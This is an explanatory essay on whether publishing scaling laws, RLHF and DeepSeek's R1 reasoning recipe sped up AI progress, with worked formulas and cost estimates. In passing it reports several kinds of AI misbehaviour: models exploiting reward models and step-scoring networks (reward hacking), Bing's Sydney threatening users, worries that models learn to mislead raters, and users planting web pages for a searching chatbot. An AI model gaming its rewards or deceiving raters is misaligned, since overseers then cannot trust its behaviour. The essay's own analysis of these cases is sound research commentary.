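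*Thoughts on Chinchilla*, a researcher's blog post, credits the Chinchilla paper with an industry-wide shift towards smaller models and longer training. For example, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost the same split as Chinchilla's. Meta's researchers cited DeepMind's result to explain why they had not built a bigger model. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI probably understood scaling laws better when it trained GPT-4 than developers did in 2020. OpenAI has not said whether it learned this from DeepMind or worked it out itself.

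A company could have worked out the right split between model size and training data with relatively little computation. The largest runs in DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments used 3 × 10²¹ operations, about half a percent of the computation used to train Gopher. A company about to use a hundred times that much on one model had good reason to check the split first. Yet several companies, including DeepMind with Gopher, trained oversized models in the two years after OpenAI published its advice. Some lab may have found the mistake and kept quiet, but the sizes in the table suggest that most had not found it. Without DeepMind's paper, some developers might have gone on wasting computation for another year or more.

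Publication may have delayed the correction as well as spread it. A lab that had not read OpenAI's advice would have had to run its own experiments to decide how to split compute between model size and training data, and might have found the even split. With a respected answer in print, those experiments must have seemed a poor use of chips.

### Were the scaling researchers responsible for the race?

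Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, four of the ten people who wrote the OpenAI paper, later helped found Anthropic, a company that describes safety as its purpose. So did Jack Clark and Chris Olah, whom they had thanked for comments. Some critics who are worried about advanced AI argue that this group did much to bring the danger closer.

The critics ask why people who wanted more time for safety research would publish evidence that bigger models reliably get better, and then a paper on GPT-3, a model ten times larger than its densely connected predecessors. They also object to how the group built GPT-3. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues favoured more gradual steps. Critics can also quote Anthropic's later warning that rapid AI progress "may trigger competitive races".

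The usual reply is that somebody else would have scaled up language models soon anyway. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he and his later co-founders were "among the first to recognize" scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. Baidu's work and the near-simultaneous paper confirm that others were not far behind. Hao also reports the argument that OpenAI should scale as fast as it could, without releasing the model immediately, so that it would be ahead when the dangers arrived. The critics answer that the safety work that followed was superficial, and that any company selling a chatbot would have had to do it.

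Critics also deny that scaling was inevitable. According to Hao, Google's leaders declined to concentrate the company's computing power on one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for something so speculative. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought forward the arrival of a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years.

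This evidence counts much more against the decision to build GPT-3 than against the decision to publish the scaling laws. Google could read the laws from January 2020, but it published PaLM more than two years later, and by Hao's account its leaders still held off pooling the company's computation until ChatGPT appeared. The paper alone seems to have done little to start a race. Few others in 2020 were willing to spend millions of dollars based on a scaling curve, and OpenAI was willing to do so before it published. The inevitability reply is a stronger defense of publishing the laws than of building GPT-3. Other researchers were already finding the laws, but that does not show that another company would have paid for a GPT-3 in 2020.

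The charge of shortening timelines therefore depends mostly on what OpenAI built and showed, which later persuaded other developers. Amodei and his colleagues share responsibility for that with the OpenAI executives who backed them. The critics' case is weak if it relies only on the published laws. A DeepMind paper gave competitors a larger and more certain saving, and critics of Anthropic's founders seldom mention it.

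### How far the laws still guide developers

Developers still plan runs with scaling laws, but few now treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model. A company with millions of users will often pay for extra training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. This took more than twice as much computation as training GPT-3, though the model is less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size.

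The published formulas also leave a lot out. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to dense transformers, which use every parameter for every prediction. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time and need their own scaling rules. Reinforcement learning has also become a large part of training, and when Amodei returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer remarked that there was no public scaling law for it.

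A scaling law describes one training method. When a lab finds a better method, the constants change and the lab has to fit the curve again, so no one could have used the old constants to forecast the faster fall in loss that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. The papers' lasting contribution is the procedure of running many small experiments before paying for a large one, which any lab can repeat in private.

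## What did publishing reinforcement learning from human feedback change?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who worked on OpenAI's scaling laws, also worked on RLHF. Most of the people who developed it for language models were safety researchers who worried that more capable systems would pursue unintended goals. They published the method partly so that others could study its flaws and build on it. OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT, and safety researchers have argued ever since about whether the work did more good than harm.

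### How RLHF works

Developers usually start with a pretrained model that they have tuned on example answers. They sample several answers to the same prompt and ask people to choose the best one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between answers because their numerical ratings were inconsistent.

Next, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer y a score r(y). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned a pair of scores into a probability:

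P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model's predicted probability depends only on the gap between the scores, as with Elo ratings in chess. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. It predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about 2.7 times as large.

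Finally, the language model writes a great many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. The reward model is reliable only for the kind of text it has seen, so a language model that chases its score too hard ends up writing strange text that scores well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, which they took from earlier research on music and dialogue:

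R(y) = r(y) − β ln(π(y) / ρ(y))

Here ρ(y) is the probability that the original model would write answer y, π(y) is the probability that the tuned model would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the tuned model has become 20 times as likely as the original to write answer A, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.30 and A's reward falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The reward model scores an odd answer C higher, at 2.0, but the original model would almost never have written it. If the tuned model is a million times as likely to write C, the penalty is about 1.38 and C's reward falls to 0.62, so training favors A.

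### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

By 2012, several teams had taught simple agents from people's preferences. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, made the idea work with deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and usually took three to five seconds to pick the better one. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward formula. The researchers connected the work to the safety problem that hand-written rewards often favour behaviour their writers do not want.

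Ziegler and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to language in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. When the model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons to write in a given style, people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. Even after 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The team released its code and some of its comparisons.

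In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained and monitored their labellers much more closely. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. The tuned models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the equivalent gap at the next size up. OpenAI released more than 64,000 of the labellers' comparisons between summaries.

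In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (March 2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 and to the full range of tasks that OpenAI's customers requested. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. People preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

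By the 6ND rule, the smaller model took about 1/135 as much computation to pretrain on the same text. Judged only by people's preferences, RLHF would have a compute multiplier above 100, equivalent to more than two years of progress at tenfold annual growth. The gain disappears on other measures. The small model knew no more than before, and tuning made the models worse at several academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some pretraining text back in, but the tuned models still trailed GPT-3 on some tests, including translation. RLHF mostly let customers use more of the ability a model already had.

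The method in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper also took little computation. The final reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Competitors could learn from the paper how large the datasets were and some mistakes to avoid, such as using reward models with 175 billion parameters, which could be unstable. The team used 6 billion instead. OpenAI did not publish the trained models or its customers' prompts.

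OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, with InstructGPT's methods and slightly different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies.

### Did RLHF make ChatGPT possible?

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early research and left OpenAI in 2021, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. He argued that someone had to build the basic method and see where it failed before anyone could make much progress on harder problems, such as models that learn to mislead the people who rate them. He wrote that before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical.

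He thought the acceleration was small because RLHF did not yet matter much to revenue, imitation of good examples worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable. His wild guess was that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also warned that unhelpful models would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly.

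Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, disagreed. He replied that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would have done the same work soon, since Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

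Christiano later estimated that the ChatGPT release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centres, so $10 billion now looks far too low a figure for the investment that followed ChatGPT, though a lot of that money would have come anyway.

The two men disagree mainly about what OpenAI could have built without RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues compared their largest InstructGPT model with several alternatives of the same size. The last column converts each result into Elo points, using 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons that InstructGPT won.

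| Alternative | How often people preferred InstructGPT | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without tuning | 85% | about 300 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0, a public collection of language tasks | 79% | about 230 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN, a similar collection | 78% | about 220 |
| GPT-3 tuned on contractors' example answers | 73% | about 175 |
| GPT-3 without tuning, but with examples in the prompt | 71% | about 155 |

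These figures count against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. Training on public task collections did especially badly because they consist largely of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Even training on example answers written for the purpose left a gap of about 175 Elo points. For comparison, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed in 2024 that GPT-4 had gained about 100 Elo points since its release, and John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, attributed most of that gain to better post-training. This is a rough comparison because the raters and the rival models were different. Some of the 175-point gap may also reflect extra human effort, since OpenAI's imitation model learned from about 13,000 prompts, while the reward model had rankings for another 33,000.

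But OpenAI had another way to use that effort. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* points out that the InstructGPT models the company offered through its paid service used the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI apparently trained one of them, text-davinci-002, to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest. It released text-davinci-003, which it trained with full RLHF, only a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which 003 was only modestly better, but these are weaker evidence than a controlled test because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

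Schulman's account falls between the two positions. He told Patel that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough to make something like ChatGPT. He said several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers each time, could have come "pretty close", though doing so would have been "non-trivial".

Habryka's best counterexample was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023. He believed Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF, and concluded that such models were not commercially viable. But the claim about its training was an outsider's guess. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggests it was poorly trained in general. Bing also searched the web, so users could plant pages for it to find.

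The rest of the evidence suggests that the product mattered more than the algorithm. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities were not substantially different from its predecessors'. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on sale for almost a year. ChatGPT added a free chat window and training on conversations. Forbes reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn before reviving it in November.

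Christiano is therefore probably right that OpenAI could have made a popular chatbot without reinforcement learning, though it would have been somewhat worse and perhaps taken a few months longer. Habryka has the stronger argument if RLHF includes every way of training a model on people's judgements of its own answers, because each workable alternative relied on such judgements, and OpenAI had learned how to collect them through years of safety research.

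The research may also have sped up AI development by giving researchers a reason to build larger language models. Amodei has said that he and his colleagues scaled up language models because smaller ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Christiano thinks the stronger charge against safety researchers is that they helped train large language models at all. He treats this as separate from RLHF, but the two are hard to separate if Amodei is right.

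Little of this shows what publishing changed, because OpenAI could still have released ChatGPT if it had kept all its RLHF research after 2017 secret. It invented the method for language models, owned the best model to use it on, and launched the product.

### What other developers did with the papers

The papers could speed up only developers who had not done the research themselves, and for years few of them used the method. Hardly anyone outside a handful of labs had a language model good enough to be worth tuning this way. DeepMind released details of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT. That weakens Habryka's claim about other labs only slightly, because Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model feedback team, also worked on Sparrow. DeepMind and Anthropic both got the method through people who had already worked on it, as well as through papers.

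In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic then replaced human labels for harmful answers with AI feedback guided by a short list of written principles. People still supplied the feedback on helpfulness. The researchers wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, which might one day do things that people can't check. They also wanted to work faster by changing the principles without collecting new human labels, which would appeal even to a company with no interest in safety.

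The clearest gain from open publication came from a university. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), researchers at Stanford showed how to train on human comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They started from a mathematical fact about the penalised reward in RLHF. The tuned model that maximises it is

π*(y) = ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranged, this gives the reward in terms of the two models:

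r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / ρ(y)) + β ln Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Put into the preference formula, this gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = β ln(π(A) / ρ(A)) − β ln(π(B) / ρ(B))

Every probability here comes from the language model or a frozen copy of its original version, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons, with the same −ln P loss they would have used for the reward model.

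Direct preference optimisation (DPO) matched or outperformed existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler code and more stable training. It was unclear whether a model trained this way handles unfamiliar prompts as well as one trained with a separate reward model. The Stanford researchers built on the preference formula and the penalty, both available in published papers, so this improvement might have come much later if OpenAI had kept its work private.

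Open-weight developers adopted both RLHF and DPO. Meta used RLHF with more than a million human comparisons to train Llama 2, released in July 2023, sixteen months after the InstructGPT paper. For Llama 3 a year later, it chose DPO, having found that it needed less compute than PPO for large models and produced models that followed instructions better.

It is harder to tell how much the papers sped this up. Ziegler and colleagues cite a separate team that was using human ratings and reinforcement learning to improve summaries at the same time, so the central idea would have been public by 2019 anyway. OpenAI added evidence that the method worked on very large models, and practical advice on hiring and instructing labellers. Companies trying to compete with ChatGPT in 2023 probably saved some months of trial and error by reading that evidence and advice.

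### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

Developers now focus much of their reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. They still use learned preferences for what a program can't check, including tone, writing quality, and when to refuse a request. In the last stage of training DeepSeek's R1, for example, rule-based checks rewarded correct reasoning, and reward models scored answers to general questions for helpfulness and harmlessness. For open-ended tasks in Kimi K2's training in 2025, Moonshot AI had the model grade its own answers against written criteria, an approach close to Constitutional AI.

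Leading closed labs have published too little about their 2026 models to show what share of training still depends on human comparisons. Those comparisons matter less than they did in 2022 because AI feedback is cheaper. Developers still use the underlying method of learning a reward from judgements, whether people or AI models make them.

### When a safety method also makes a better product

Ouyang and colleagues hoped that other developers would adopt their method. They argued that companies will avoid a safety method that makes a model worse at other tasks, a penalty they call an "alignment tax", so they worked to reduce it. They also told readers that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. RLHF's low cost made it easy to adopt as a safety measure and also made it attractive to anyone selling a chatbot.

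InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not others. When it had to answer using only information in the prompt, it made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when it was asked to be toxic. Training had made the model more obedient, which helps malicious users as well as well-meaning ones.

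One of Christiano's critics argued that safety researchers either achieved nothing by developing RLHF first, because companies would have done it anyway, or sped up AI by developing something companies would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has value, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. This is a fair answer, but an early start also benefits product teams, and its value for safety depends on whether researchers can use the extra time.

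Christiano wanted RLHF early as a foundation for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question too hard to judge alone. He expected these methods to give interesting results on models about the size of GPT-3's mid-sized versions, but he conceded that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did not go well even on GPT-3. He called this miscalculation the most compelling argument against the value of the early work, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on problems that small models were good enough to study.

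## What did publishing reasoning-model recipes change?

OpenAI published its RLHF research years before it had a chatbot to sell. But on 12 September 2024, when it launched a preview of o1, the first reasoning model to attract wide attention, it described the training only in outline. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on many tests, and published its weights and a paper explaining the training method.

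For four months, other developers knew that such a model could exist but had no proven recipe for one. This is about as close as AI development comes to a natural experiment on the value of publishing a method, though it isn't a clean one, because DeepSeek released the paper and the weights on the same day and other labs kept working in the meantime.

### What outsiders knew in September 2024

OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Scores rose smoothly with more of this training and with more time spent thinking. OpenAI did not disclose the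 algorithm, the rewards, the training problems or the amount of computation.

OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary, partly for competitive advantage. Epoch AI later noted that this might matter because a modest amount of training on good reasoning traces can turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

Many parts of the recipes were already public. By 2022 researchers had shown that models solve more problems when they write out their steps, and that they improve when trained on their own solutions that reached correct answers. DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 published work on process rewards, which score each step of a solution as well as the final answer. In 2024 several groups studied test-time computation, the computation a model uses while answering. DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper, from February 2024, introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm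 that the company later used for R1.

The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, an openly documented model, in November 2024, after o1 but before DeepSeek's R1. The institute rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. A well-informed reader therefore knew most of the techniques before the R1 paper, but had little evidence about which ones mattered.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made the simpler one, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, V3, without showing it examples of good reasoning. The model had to write its reasoning and then its answer in a fixed format. A program gave separate rewards for a correct answer and for following the format.

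The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the whole group. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving the format reward aside. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the scores are

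- correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training makes the 4 correct answers more likely and the 12 wrong ones less likely, pushing each correct answer three times as hard as each wrong one. If 12 of the 16 were correct, the scores would be +0.58 and −1.73, so the rare mistakes would get the stronger push. If all 16 were right, or all wrong, they would all get the same score and the model would learn nothing from the question.

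To keep each update small, GRPO limits how much credit an answer can earn. Let qᵢ be the probability that the updated model writes answer i, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The algorithm maximises the average of

min(qᵢAᵢ, clip(qᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ)

minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The clip function holds qᵢ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, making a correct answer more than 20% likelier earns no further credit.

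PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for RLHF, has the same limit but usually needs a second network, about as large as the language model, to predict the reward from a half-finished answer. This is hard when the model may later notice a mistake and change course. GRPO drops that network, which saves memory and tuning, though its results are not much better. DeepSeek compared the two in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the work published in *Nature* in 2025. With its usual settings, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did almost as well after careful tuning.

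GRPO depends on a good base model because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same result. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has only about a 15% chance of containing a correct one. If it solves the problem 15% of the time, the chance is about 93%. This helps explain Epoch AI's view that most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a strong, cheap base model. DeepSeek had published the weights of that base model, V3, and a detailed report on it in December 2024.

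R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek made R1 in four further stages:

1. It collected a few thousand long worked solutions and trained the V3 base model to imitate them. Many came from R1-Zero, and people and a language model had rewritten them to be readable.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly reduced performance.
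3. It had the resulting model answer many problems, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained the V3 base model on the whole set.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on all kinds of requests, now with reward models as well as programs.

DeepSeek left the learned reward models until the end of training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that they became workable only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. The later stages also improved the model's problem solving. R1-Zero solved 17% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and R1 solved 34%, with gains at every stage in between.

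### How good were the results?

The table gives scores on AIME 2024, averaged over single attempts.

| Model | Score | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| V3 base model, before reinforcement learning | 15.6% | DeepSeek's January 2025 paper |
| R1-Zero | 71.0% | DeepSeek's January 2025 paper |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | *Nature* version, 2025 |
| R1 | 79.8% | Both versions |
| o1, September 2024 | 74.4% | OpenAI |
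| o1, December 2024 | 79.2% | OpenAI figure, cited by DeepSeek |

The two figures for R1-Zero differ by about one problem on a 15-question exam, so both support the same conclusion. In January, DeepSeek also reported that R1-Zero scored 86.7% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

The 2024 problems were online before DeepSeek finished training, so the model might have seen some of them. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions but admitted this could not catch paraphrases. On the 2025 exam, which came out after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75% and o1 solved 80%, so most of the gain seems real.

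### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek's account of its failures was useful partly because outsiders were already trying the approaches that had failed. One was process rewards. DeepSeek found it hard to define a "step" in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and the model learned to exploit the network that judged the steps. Retraining that network took more computation and complicated the work.

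The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind had used to master the board game Go. The method splits an answer into parts and explores different continuations, guided by a network that estimates how promising each one is. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game. When DeepSeek limited the branching, the search got stuck on mediocre answers. The guiding network was also hard to train. DeepSeek added that its failures did not prove that either approach could never work.

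OpenAI's published work may have misled readers. The company had published a well-known paper on process rewards, and its o1 announcement mentioned a learned scoring function for choosing among answers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* that until R1 the field had been "staring at potentially misleading blog posts".

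DeepSeek did not report until the *Nature* version that its first attempts at reinforcement learning had failed. It had tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model and on a 16-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its network for each word. Neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and as their answers grew longer, they mostly repeated themselves. The method worked on models of 32 billion parameters and above. A university team that tried a small general model in February 2025 could not have known this. DeepSeek did get gains from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, so size was not the only factor.

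### What the news of o1 set off

Other developers produced reasoning models before they could read DeepSeek's recipe. DeepSeek had released a smaller preview, R1-Lite-Preview, in November 2024, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, also from late 2024, solved half of the AIME 2024 problems. Moonshot AI published Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* discusses the two together because their makers reached similar results with different reinforcement learning methods. Moonshot's researchers also did not use tree search or process rewards.

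Leading American labs may have been even faster. Epoch AI reported hearsay, which it found plausible, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning training about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

Strong teams therefore took roughly two to four months to rediscover the method after the o1 announcement. Some of them had started earlier, so this timing overstates the announcement's effect. DeepSeek had its algorithm by February 2024. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly trained V3 on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so it had a working reasoning model before V3 came out in December 2024. DeepSeek might well have reached R1 without o1, though perhaps with less urgency.

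Another possible explanation for R1's success is that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed this and cited "substantial evidence" but gave no details. DeepSeek conceded that the web pages in V3's pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI models, but denied adding such material on purpose in the last phase of pretraining.

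If borrowed answers were the main cause of R1's performance, the recipe should do little for a model that had never seen reasoning traces. DeepSeek therefore tested it on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 existed. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version solved 7.9%. The result shows that the recipe works without o1, but not that R1 owed nothing to OpenAI's models.

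### What the published recipe added

The method was unusually valuable. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed around 10 times as much pretraining compute to match reasoning models on mathematics and science tests, with a range from 1 to 100 times. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, that is a year of progress. Epoch also warned that reasoning models do better partly because they think for longer on each question, which users pay for every time. Comparing versions of Anthropic's Claude, it attributed roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to longer thinking.

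Companies that already had reasoning models could gain only a little from DeepSeek's paper, while universities, start-ups and companies that had committed to process rewards or tree search could gain much more. Huan Sun, an AI researcher, told Scientific American for *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that R1 had been "quite influential" and had probably affected most of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models.

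Within days of DeepSeek publishing its recipe, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the training code and data that DeepSeek had not released. DeepSeek's researchers list it and two other projects among the work their approach inspired.

The s1 project, from Stanford and other institutions, also appeared within two weeks of R1, but it is weaker evidence for the effect of the recipe. Its researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 reasoning examples collected from a Google reasoning model. They needed access to a model that showed its reasoning, but they did not need GRPO.

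DAPO, a method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, gives a rough measure of what DeepSeek's paper left out. DeepSeek had reported that large-scale reinforcement learning took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47% on AIME 2024. The DAPO team reached only about 30% when they applied plain GRPO to a model of the same family. They then made several changes to the algorithm and the data, such as skipping questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, and reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

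Even a large company with many chips needed about two months, and some inventions of its own, to reproduce DeepSeek's result from its description. The DAPO team released its code and data, so the next group could start from there. If strong teams needed two to four months after o1 to rediscover the methods themselves, they had little to gain from a recipe that took two months to put into practice. The R1 paper probably gave weaker teams reasoning methods many months sooner, since they might have needed a year to find them or might never have found them.

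### How much computation did it take?

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of its parameters for each one. By the 6ND rule, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's January paper did not report how much computation the reinforcement learning took, so Epoch AI estimated it from the number of training steps and the average answer length. Epoch had to take the number of questions per step and answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work. It estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ operations, or about $1 million, but said that uncertainty about the batch size alone could make this estimate twice too high.

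The *Nature* version settled the question by reporting that R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and that all the reasoning stages together took 147,000. DeepSeek put the total cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At the chip speed and utilisation Epoch assumed for pretraining, R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours come to about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, around a fifth of Epoch's estimate. All the reasoning stages together used about 5.5% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. These figures cover only the final runs, not failed attempts.

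Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Its estimate for o1 is a "speculative" 4 × 10²⁵, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little computation for the later training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI says that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computation o1's reasoning stage took. If the tenfold gap is real, nearly all of it comes from pretraining the base models, so it can't show that DeepSeek's reasoning recipe was more efficient than OpenAI's.

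Competitors could also see from R1's cost that the reasoning stage was cheap enough to begin without a giant budget. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions.

### Did the leading American labs learn anything from R1?

There is little sign that OpenAI learned the main idea from R1. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023. It announced o3 in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's paper, and had used ten times as much computation to train it as it had for o1. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Outsiders can infer from his remark that the two recipes overlapped, but not much about whether OpenAI learned anything new.

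Leading labs could still have learned smaller things. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning worked directly on a base model, without first training it on worked examples, and gave evidence against tree search. Both findings may have been new to some labs. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published enough about their training for outsiders to check, and both have a motive to play down what they learned from a competitor.

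In the best-documented case of American borrowing from DeepSeek, Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models partly on answers generated by R1. But this relied more on DeepSeek's released model than on its recipe, and Llama-Nemotron did not advance the private frontier. R1 probably did little to improve the best unreleased models, at least directly.

### What the reports of 2025 and 2026 disclose

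In the *Nature* version, DeepSeek listed its training problems by type, including 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science. It explained that it had left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily mark them. It also published prompts, settings, costs, and an example of a model whose reward kept rising while its programming scores fell. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* notes that AI companies rarely let outside scientists examine a model for publication.

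DeepSeek released the weights, the code for running the model and a sample of the data, but it still withheld what a competitor would need to repeat the work exactly, including the training code and the 800,000 examples from the third stage. It also gave no figure for the cost of its experiments.

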